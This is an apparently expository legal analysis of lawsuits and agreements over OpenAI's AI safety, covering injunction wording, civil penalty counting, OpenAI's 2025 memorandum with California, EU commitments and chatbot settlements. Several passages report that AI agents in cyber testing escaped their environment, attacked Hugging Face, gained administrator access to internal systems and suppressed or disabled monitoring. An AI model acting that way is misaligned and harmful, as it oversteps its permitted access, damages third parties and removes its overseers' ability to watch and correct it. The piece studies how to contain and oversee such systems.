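A plaintiff can ask for an order near the beginning of a case or at the end, after proving it. An early order, called a preliminary injunction, is meant to protect people while the case continues. The judge has to predict who will win and compare the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

Public authorities in California have an advantage when they ask for an injunction. Under a 1983 ruling of the state's supreme court, if a law expressly allows injunctions and the authority shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions, and the state has used it to challenge a whole business model. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered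 Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors, and an appeals court upheld the order that October. The order never took effect, because the courts had suspended it during the appeal and in November voters approved a ballot measure that let the companies keep their model.

Whether the order comes early or late, the judge needs evidence that the harm is likely to recur, because an injunction is meant to prevent future violations. If OpenAI's improvements since July work, the judge may find little left to order. California's best answer is to point to the record of more than 80 incidents and to its allegation that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state also alleges, according to Headwaters Wire, that OpenAI announced on September 25 a pause in training its most capable models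 and ended it on October 1. If OpenAI did lift its own pause after six days, the judge has some reason to prefer an order to voluntary measures.

The measure must also fit the violation. If the state proves that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a poorly isolated environment, an order to isolate it properly would fit, but an order to stop training all new models would fit only if the state could show that nothing narrower would work. California judges can also refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy or supervise a company for years. The Hugging Face facts make this less of a problem than in a suit about AI in general, because the state can point to a particular failure and ask OpenAI to repair it.

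The wording of an order affects when a company must comply. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something new, while an order to refrain from something usually stays in force. If a judge ordered OpenAI to build a monitoring system, OpenAI could appeal and might not have to build anything for a year or more. If the judge instead forbade it to run certain models without monitoring, it might have to comply throughout the appeal. Wording an order as a prohibition does not always keep it in force, however, because appeals courts also consider whether the order in effect makes the company change what it was doing before.

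### LabMD and the trouble with "reasonable"

California alleges that OpenAI lacked the "safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". That wording may be specific enough for an accusation, but it would be too vague for a court order. The best-known example of this problem is *LabMD v. FTC*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2018.

An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file of personal information about some 9,300 people. The FTC decided that the company's poor data security was an unfair practice and ordered it to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the practice was unfair, but it threw out the order because the FTC had not told LabMD to do or stop doing anything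 specific.

The judges illustrated the problem with a hypothetical later hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD has not adopted some security measure, and its expert testifies that no reasonable program would omit it. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program could. The measure is not in the order, so the judge cannot say that LabMD clearly disobeyed the order. If the judge sides with the FTC's expert anyway, the measure becomes a new term of the order. This can repeat with other measures until the judge is more or less managing the company's data security.

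Courts reject the word "reasonable" in injunctions because disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, and they will not punish people for guessing wrongly about what a judge meant. Juries in negligence cases regularly decide what was reasonable, but they do so after an injury, and a defendant found liable usually pays for it.

*LabMD* does not bind the San Francisco judge, since it comes from a federal court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But California courts also require injunctions to be clear enough that a defendant knows what to do and a judge can check whether the defendant has complied. After *LabMD*, the FTC began putting more specific requirements into its data security orders, such as encryption, access controls and staff training, and demanding more from the outside assessors who check compliance.

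An order in the California case would therefore need more detail than the demands made public so far. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Both are suitable subjects for an order, but the description does not specify what would count as secure. This is not a serious defect at the start of a case, because the state can propose exact wording once it has seen OpenAI's records.

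### What other plaintiffs have asked for

The requests in the other states' suits range from some that a judge could easily put into an order to some that would probably fail for the same reason the order against LabMD did.

Florida's June complaint requests one of the easier safety measures for a judge to order. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from users under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A judge can tell whether a company has obtained consent, and a federal statute already describes how to obtain it. The parties could still argue about how OpenAI should determine which users are under 13.

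In September Florida went much further and asked for a preliminary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It also said that government standards should apply to the whole industry.

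Florida may have trouble connecting this request to its case. Its complaint alleges mainly that ChatGPT harmed children and other users, and a preliminary injunction should protect people from the wrongs the plaintiff alleges. The state's strongest link is its allegation that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, which would support a demand for outside review of tests before release, a narrower measure than oversight of all development. A judge would also have to say who the overseer is, what it can inspect, and whether it can stop a model or only give advice.

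The eight states that sued on October 14 were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates and strengthen its protections for users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). An order for age checks or an outside audit would suit these claims, because a judge could define it and connect it to the harm. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, as Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports. This gives it a further advantage, because a statute about the design of online services for children gives a judge more definite duties to enforce than a general ban on unfair practices. OpenAI can reply that it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with parental controls and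 stronger safeguards, so the states will have to show what is still missing.

Some of the eight states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. This is the most ambitious safety demand in any of the state suits, and probably the least enforceable as the press describes it. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, and people disagree about which values a model should be aligned with. The phrase "improve themselves" is also unclear. It might cover a model that writes part of the code for its successor, or one that suggests a better way to clean training data.

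The demand also reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally a company may do something until somebody proves it is unlawful. Here OpenAI would have to prove its model was safe before it could proceed, much as a drug company must before selling a new drug. Drug regulators have large scientific staffs to assess such proof, whereas a state trial judge has to choose between the experts the parties hire.

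Oregon's November suit seeks $2 billion from OpenAI for harm to children. Paying that would hurt the company far more than paying the sums likely for 80 testing incidents, but a payment alone would not specify what OpenAI should change.

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits made the broadest request in a suit they filed in San Francisco on November 12. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to Athrappully, the proposed order would bar each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its most capable current model. Because the order would cover five leading developers at once, it would largely avoid OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

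A ban on more capable models would still need to define "more capable". A new model might be better than the old one at biology and worse at hacking, or equally able but ten times cheaper to run. The nonprofits could choose a set of tests and forbid any model that scores higher on any of them, which a judge could enforce. But that would also forbid a model that was better at detecting cyberattacks.

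Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property because of the practice, since the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which makes their case possible. They would then have to persuade a judge that halting much of an industry is a job for the courts rather than the legislature. Their evidence on the danger is unusually good for such a case because much of it comes from the companies' own executives, but the judge could believe all of it and still leave the remedy to lawmakers.

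### Turning "test models safely" into an enforceable term

Suppose that California wins and the judge wants OpenAI to test its models safely. An order to "test models safely" would fail, as the order against LabMD did. A usable order might bar OpenAI from running any covered model with its release safeguards removed unless five conditions hold. It might define "covered model" and the conditions as follows, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

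| Part of the term | Possible wording | What it gives up when the technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defined systems | Any model that solves at least half the tasks in a named hacking test | The test becomes outdated, or several weaker models together do what one covered model could |
| Required act | Run the model only on machines with no connection to the public internet | Tests that need live websites become impossible, and agents may find routes that the order does not mention |
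| Record | Log every command and attempted connection, store the logs where the model cannot alter them, and keep them for two years | Agents may produce more records than people can read |
| Outside check | An independent firm tries to break out of the environment before the first run and every 90 days | The firm may be less skilled at this than the newest models |
| Deadline | Report any outside connection to the attorney general within 24 hours of its appearing in the logs | Agents may do serious damage in much less than 24 hours |
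| Consequence | Stop running the model until the independent firm confirms that OpenAI has fixed the fault | Useful safety research on the same model stops too |

This detail is most clearly useful in a later dispute. If the logs record an outside connection on Monday morning and OpenAI reports it on Thursday, the company has broken the order, and the judge does not need an expert to say whether its conduct was reasonable.

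Data breach laws often give companies around 72 hours to report, but that would have been too long in the Hugging Face incident. The attack lasted about 60 hours, so OpenAI could have reported it after it was over and still met the deadline. The starting point matters even more. A deadline that ran from when OpenAI discovered the problem would not have started during the attack, because the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face afterwards. Starting from the entry in the logs avoids this and gives OpenAI a reason to read them.

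Bonta alleges that agents also compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An order that mentions only the public internet would still allow an environment connected to the company's internal systems. The judge could add those systems to the order, but agents might find a third route that nobody listed.

A broader term would survive such changes better. The judge could forbid OpenAI from letting a covered model affect any computer outside its test environment, by whatever route. This is definite, because the result either happens or doesn't, and it leaves the company free to choose its methods. But OpenAI would violate it only once a model had already got out, while an order about methods can address a bad test environment before then. The better order would probably contain both, with the ban on outside effects as the main duty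 and a few required methods.

Deciding which systems the order should cover is harder. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so dangerous models would gradually fall below it. A hacking test measures the danger more directly, but it depends on OpenAI testing honestly and on the test bringing out the model's full ability, and it might miss newer kinds of danger. The judge could let an outside expert update the test every year, but OpenAI could then object that the expert, not the court, was deciding what the order meant. To reduce this problem, the order can allow the expert only to replace old tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, and give OpenAI a month to challenge any change before the judge.

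No such wording guarantees safety. An independent firm could fail to escape from an environment that a better model escapes from a month later. The order would still give the state a record of what the agents did and a right to see it promptly, which the state says it did not have in July.

### How courts count violations

The attorney general is also seeking money. In a state suit under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge must impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The law does not define what counts as a single violation for every kind of conduct, so California courts decide case by case, considering the type of misconduct, how often the company repeated it and the number of victims.

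Courts have counted violations in several ways. In 1973 the state's supreme court counted one violation for each person to whom sellers had made false statements, however many statements that person heard. In a case about misleading price comparisons by the online retailer Overstock, the trial judge counted days and set a penalty of about $6.8 million. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading communications such as brochures, at $1,250 each. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of that penalty in 2022 but removed the part for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the sales staff said in them.

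The choice of unit greatly changes the total penalty in the OpenAI case. The following totals assume the maximum penalty and one defendant. International Business Times UK reported the figure of about 700 agents, and Headwaters Wire reported the number of hostile actions, both based on the complaint. The figure of 10 million users is hypothetical.

| What the court counts | Violations | Penalty at $2,500 each |
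|---|---|---|
| Days of the attack, rounded up | 3 | $7,500 |
| Losses of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Hostile actions by those agents | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Users misled about safety | 10 million | $25 billion |

California has sued two OpenAI entities and is seeking a penalty against each. If both were responsible for every violation, the totals would double, so the penalties for 80 incidents would be $400,000. That is still trivial for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, and much less than a secure test environment would cost.

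The $25 billion figure is not realistic either. The state would have to show that misleading assurances about testing reached those 10 million people, and most ChatGPT users have probably never read about how OpenAI contains its experiments. The judge must also consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and what the company can afford, and can set the penalty far below $2,500 a user. At $5 a user, the total would be $50 million. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also rules out a penalty grossly out of proportion to the offence.

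Oregon's demand may depend on a similar calculation. Its consumer law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, ten times California's figure. If the whole $2 billion came from these penalties, the state would need 80,000 violations, which is plausible if it can count each child who used ChatGPT as one.

The other money that California seeks is also hard to calculate. The Associated Press reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, but an internal test earns nothing by itself. The state would have to estimate how much sooner OpenAI released a product, or how much money it saved, by testing carelessly. Restitution would return money that people paid to OpenAI as a result of unfair or deceptive practices. It would not cover Hugging Face's repair costs, because Hugging Face did not pay that money to OpenAI.

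The claim that would best support a safety order concerns how OpenAI runs its tests, but it gives California few violations to penalize if a court counts incidents. The deception claim could yield millions of violations, though it mainly supports an order about what OpenAI tells the public. The state has good reason to pursue both, because the risk of a very large penalty for deception could persuade OpenAI to accept testing duties that a judge might hesitate to impose.

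## Negotiating commitments with a public authority

OpenAI had accepted safety duties from California once before, in October 2025, without a lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the company from changing its corporate structure, but they agreed not to object after it made 20 commitments, several about who has the final say on the safety of its models. The states did not have to prove that OpenAI had harmed anyone to get these commitments.

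### How a restructuring gave two states leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that opposed the plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

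A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the most valuable asset of OpenAI's nonprofit was probably its control of a leading AI developer. Members of the public usually cannot sue a charity that misuses its assets, so an attorney general does it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice explained in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has authority under a state law that also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state.

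A long court case brought by an attorney general would have been costly for OpenAI even if the company had won. SoftBank, its main new investor, had agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to analyse the deal. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, as The Markup (2025) reported. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business, which Delaware attributes to prompting from both offices. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter sent to Bonta that month, OpenAI said that groups petitioning him had "serious misconceptions"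 about its charitable focus.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, had much less success as a private plaintiff. In *Musk v. Altman*, a federal suit in Oakland, he claimed that Sam Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission for profit. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Musk also applied to California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, but the state turned him down. OpenAI notified the court of that decision in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Bonta's office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

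Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. "We will not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan," Bonta said in a statement that TipRanks published.

The states' bargaining power came from a transaction that OpenAI wanted to complete, so most of it disappeared once the transaction closed. The states also had this power because OpenAI began as a charity. Google and Meta began as ordinary companies, so no attorney general could have demanded the same promises from them on that basis.

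### What the California memorandum requires

Under the new structure, the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group. The Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The following clauses of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) matter most for safety. Some determine who makes a decision, and others require OpenAI to act.

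| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Type of duty | Would a breach be easy to recognise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the company's directors consider only the mission | Who decides, and on what grounds | No; it depends on the directors' reasons |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions | Who decides | Only for someone who has seen the contract |
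| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Who decides | Yes, if the company overrides the committee |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | What must be done | No; the clause names no measure |
| 14 | Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Who decides | Yes |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | What must be done | Yes if there is no report; less so if the report is thin |
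| 18 | Foundation directors are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | What must be done | Yes |
| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes | What must be done | Yes |

Clause 12 is the only clause that directly requires OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it is vaguer than the order that failed in *LabMD*. OpenAI could claim to have complied by taking one modest measure a year. The duties to publish, meet and give notice are much more definite, but OpenAI could perform all of them while testing its models carelessly. The memorandum's effect on safety therefore depends mostly on the clauses about who decides.

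A settlement that relies on a committee can address dangers its drafters never imagined, whereas a list of technical measures becomes outdated. In October 2025, for example, nobody could have listed the right precautions for a model that OpenAI would be testing the following summer. But the committee will respond only if its members find out about the danger and are willing to act against the company's commercial interests.

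Clause 8 deals with those interests by requiring a special provision in the company's charter. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cost $500 million in sales and reduce a small risk of a serious cyberattack. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh the lost sales, but OpenAI's directors must not consider them. This rule also protects the directors from shareholders who think they were too cautious.

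Clause 8 is weak because a director can describe many commercial goals as part of the mission. Releasing the model early, for example, might keep OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors or pay for safety research. To prove a breach, California would have to show that the directors' real motive was money. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering other matters where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

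The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors from the Foundation's board. Clause 9 gives it oversight of safety practices while models are developed and deployed, which includes internal testing. Its exact powers are set out in a board resolution of September 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has published neither document, though Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company needs the committee's approval before it starts a risky internal experiment or only before it releases a finished model.

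Under clause 11, the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. This power is valuable because OpenAI writes those thresholds itself and could set them too high, but the clause does not require the committee to use it. A committee that approved every model without question would not break the clause, although its members might break their separate legal duty to act with care and loyalty to the mission. OpenAI can also change the committee's authority. It must notify the attorney general before making a material change, but it does not need his consent.

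The same is true of the major changes in clause 19, which are changing the company's control or mission, reducing the Foundation's share rights, and moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not begin until he has all the material facts. Three weeks is long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order but short for analysing the sale of a company this large, given that the two states needed over a year to review the restructuring.

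The agreement also made significant concessions to OpenAI. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the business at management level and was supposed to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. Not For Private Gain concludes that the outcome is much better than OpenAI's original proposal but weaker than the structure it replaced. For instance, other shareholders can now remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation also receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make its directors, including those on the safety committee, more reluctant to delay a profitable model. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, experts who spoke to CalMatters described the nonprofit's control as nominal.

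### Enforcement without a penalty schedule

None of the memorandum's 28 clauses sets a penalty. Clause 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where California would have to sue and prove a breach like any other party to a contract. No judge has entered the memorandum as an order, so a breach would not be contempt of court.

The usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation, which works poorly for safety commitments. If OpenAI published its annual report six months late, California would struggle to show that it had lost any money. The state could instead ask a judge to order OpenAI to publish the report. Such an order would help with a missing report or director, but by the time a court ruled that the company had ignored its safety committee, the model might have been on sale for a year. A clause imposing, say, $1 million for each day that OpenAI kept a model on sale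 against the committee's instructions would give the company a reason to comply from the start.

The states do have more serious threats. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI left out something important, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. He could also use his ordinary powers over charities to sue Foundation directors who neglected their duties. Both steps would be drastic, and OpenAI knows that a judge would hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into the new company.

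One strength of the memorandum is that it has no expiry date. Under clause 27, it ends only if both parties agree in writing. By contrast, FTC orders usually last 20 years, and the settlement in the Cleveland firefighters' case lasted four. OpenAI cannot wait for its duties to lapse, though a future attorney general might agree to end them or choose not to enforce them.

Delaware provides some protection against that. Its statement of no objection contains nearly all the same commitments, including the charter provision, the committee's powers, the annual report and the advance notice of major changes, but omits the promises to stay in California. Jennings can act even if California doesn't, because she made the commitments a condition of not objecting and represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries in her own right. The Foundation and the company are both Delaware corporations, so she could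 also ask the state's specialist business court to decide whether their directors had done their duty.

### The first year's record

In September 2026, eleven months after the deal, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared each of the 20 commitments with what the public knew about OpenAI's conduct. The coalition is not neutral, since it had campaigned against the restructuring, but it published its reasons for each verdict.

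| Verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; the committee's contractual approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Measures for teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
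| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | The annual report; the second Foundation-only director |

The coalition could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. It presumed compliance with eight others because it had seen no sign of a breach, but for several of these, such as the meetings, a breach would not be visible to the public. The attorneys general probably know more, but the public and other developers cannot learn much from an agreement whose results stay private.

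The best evidence that the safety committee has real influence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said that its questions and requests for data had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. This is stronger evidence than a description of the committee's powers because it is sworn testimony about releases that OpenAI postponed. Kolter did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what had worried the committee.

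The memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose the committee's decisions, and even this much became public only because a competitor sued. The trial had not undone the deal by September, four months after Kolter testified, and the Foundation still controlled the company under the October 2025 terms.

Not For Private Gain has stronger doubts about the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had been nearly dormant for years, and its reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. At the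 trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Taylor's remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers. The committee could also rely on the company's staff. Under clause 13, the company must supply whatever personnel the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation can insist on more, but most of the directors making that demand would also be directors of the company receiving it.

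When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends this arrangement as a way to avoid fragmented governance and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, because a separate board of outsiders might know little about the company it oversaw. But a director who has approved a product plan in one meeting may have to judge in another whether it is too dangerous. Both states required annual training for directors with two roles, which can remind them of this conflict without removing it.

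David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY joined both boards in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced. The appointments added to Not For Private Gain's concern about independence because, it said, their companies are prominent OpenAI customers. California would find it hard to challenge the two men on this ground, since the memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its directors count as independent.

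The OpenAI Foundation appointed its second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, on September 9, soon after the coalition's assessment and about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Under the California text, a "current" director will serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone already in office in October 2025. Delaware requires only that there be two Foundation-only directors in total. A judge would probably accept Christiano under either version, since an outsider serves the purpose of the clause at least as well as a current director would.

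Christiano is also an unusually outspoken choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is a promising start, but it will matter only if the committee's decisions change and people outside OpenAI can see the change.

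Clause 17, which requires an annual report, is the clause most likely to make this possible. OpenAI had published no report by early September, and Not For Private Gain expected the first one around late October, a year after the restructuring. The clause sets no deadline and requires only that the report cover progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a report mainly about the Foundation's grants. The coalition wants the report to also cover how often the committee intervened, which staff support the committee, and when it learned of safety incidents.

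The assessment's most serious criticism concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI staff connected suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it, and the company resumed its cyber tests on July 7 after a server crash. The memorandum covers safety decisions like these, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them at the time. The company has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but the clauses were meant to let the committee act beforehand.

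The memorandum also leaves OpenAI free to rewrite its safety policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety statute, SB 53, and with a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain describes it as narrower than the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older policy commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, while the new one says that it "may" seek their input. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new policy. The older policy remains in force, so OpenAI withdrew no promises, but it made more cautious ones in the policy that carries penalties.

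### Why California sued on other grounds

Bonta's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face incident names both the Foundation and the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Foundation is the party that signed the memorandum with him. But the state's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither requires it to prove a breach of the memorandum.

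The agreement did not prevent this suit. Under clause 23, it does not affect either party's rights in other litigation, and in clause 28 the attorney general reserves all his rights. California therefore gained OpenAI's commitments without giving up any future safety claim. Many private plaintiffs do not get such favourable terms, because a company that pays to settle usually wants a release from further claims.

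The other laws were more useful to the state than the memorandum, which has no clause on how well OpenAI must isolate a test. Under the memorandum, California would therefore have had to argue that directors put profit before the mission or that OpenAI bypassed the committee. It would have needed internal records that it says the company refused to hand over. The claims it chose do not depend on the directors' motives, and one of them carries civil penalties.

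The dispute over those records also shows a weakness in clause 18. OpenAI promised to give the attorney general's office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. The clause does not mention safety incidents, set a deadline for reporting them, or entitle the state to particular documents. When Bonta wanted details of the break-in, he had to use a subpoena, which he could have done without the memorandum. A duty to report safety incidents within 24 hours would have helped him far more in July than a quarterly meeting.

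When an incident occurred that the memorandum's safeguards should have helped prevent, California sued under general laws that it could have used without the memorandum. The state might add a claim under the memorandum later if OpenAI's records show that the company withheld information from the committee. The committee's two formal requests for delay may also have prevented harm that nobody can measure. So far, however, the memorandum has been more useful for giving people inside OpenAI the authority to object than for giving the state grounds to sue.

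In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). OpenAI would have to agree to any change, and it no longer needs his permission to restructure. But the lawsuit gives him new leverage, and a settlement could include the testing standards and penalties that the memorandum lacks.

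### Binding commitments in Europe

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, turn a company's promises into duties, even when the company isn't seeking anything from the Commission. This power applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Suppose the Commission evaluates a model and finds serious reasons to think it could help criminals attack hospitals. The Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Before doing so, it can open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer its own remedy, such as blocking certain uses and paying for outside tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

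The developer has a reason to make a good offer because the Commission could otherwise request measures, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act is less clear about the penalty for breaking a commitment. It lists ignoring a measure that the Commission requested as an offence but does not separately mention commitments. The Commission could presumably still formally request the promised measure and fine the company if it refused.

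These powers took effect only in August 2026, so the closest guide to how they might work is a similar procedure in the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos, because it feared that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok offered to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not to replace it with another designed to get around the commitment. The Commission made the offer binding 105 days after opening the case. The platform law is stronger than the AI Act on this point because it expressly allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover for breaking such a commitment.

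This procedure has advantages over the California memorandum. The Commission can use it against any developer with a covered model on the EU market, whether or not the company was ever a charity, and its power to impose fines does not end when a transaction closes. The commitments must also address a particular risk, so they are more likely to specify a measure than to reorganize a board. But the Commission must first have a serious concern about a model, whereas the memorandum's safety committee can act on a weaker suspicion.

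In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator for many technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against the social network X. X had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, an AI chatbot. Within days, X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise that a judge can enforce through contempt proceedings. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from posts that it had collected between May 7 and August 1, 2024. In September it made the promise permanent, and the regulator ended the case.

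X knew exactly what it had to do, and the regulator did not have to prove in a full trial that the training was illegal. OpenAI's memorandum contains no comparable safety commitment, one where a single breach would be both obvious and punishable as contempt. The trade-off was that X's promise was very narrow. It covered less than three months of data and did not settle whether X could train Grok on Europeans' later posts. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into that broader question in April 2025.

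## Settling with injured users

Injured people and their families can also bargain for safety measures when they settle, but the public may never learn whether they did. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over her son's suicide. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others, and neither side published the terms.

### What Character.AI changed and what it may have promised

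Character.AI made its most important known change before it settled. In October 2025 it announced that by November 25 it would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The company described the steps as "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

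The lawsuits probably helped bring about the limits, but no judge had ordered them, and the company was free to lift them later. A state could sue for deception if the company lifted the limits while still advertising them, but probably not if it announced the change.

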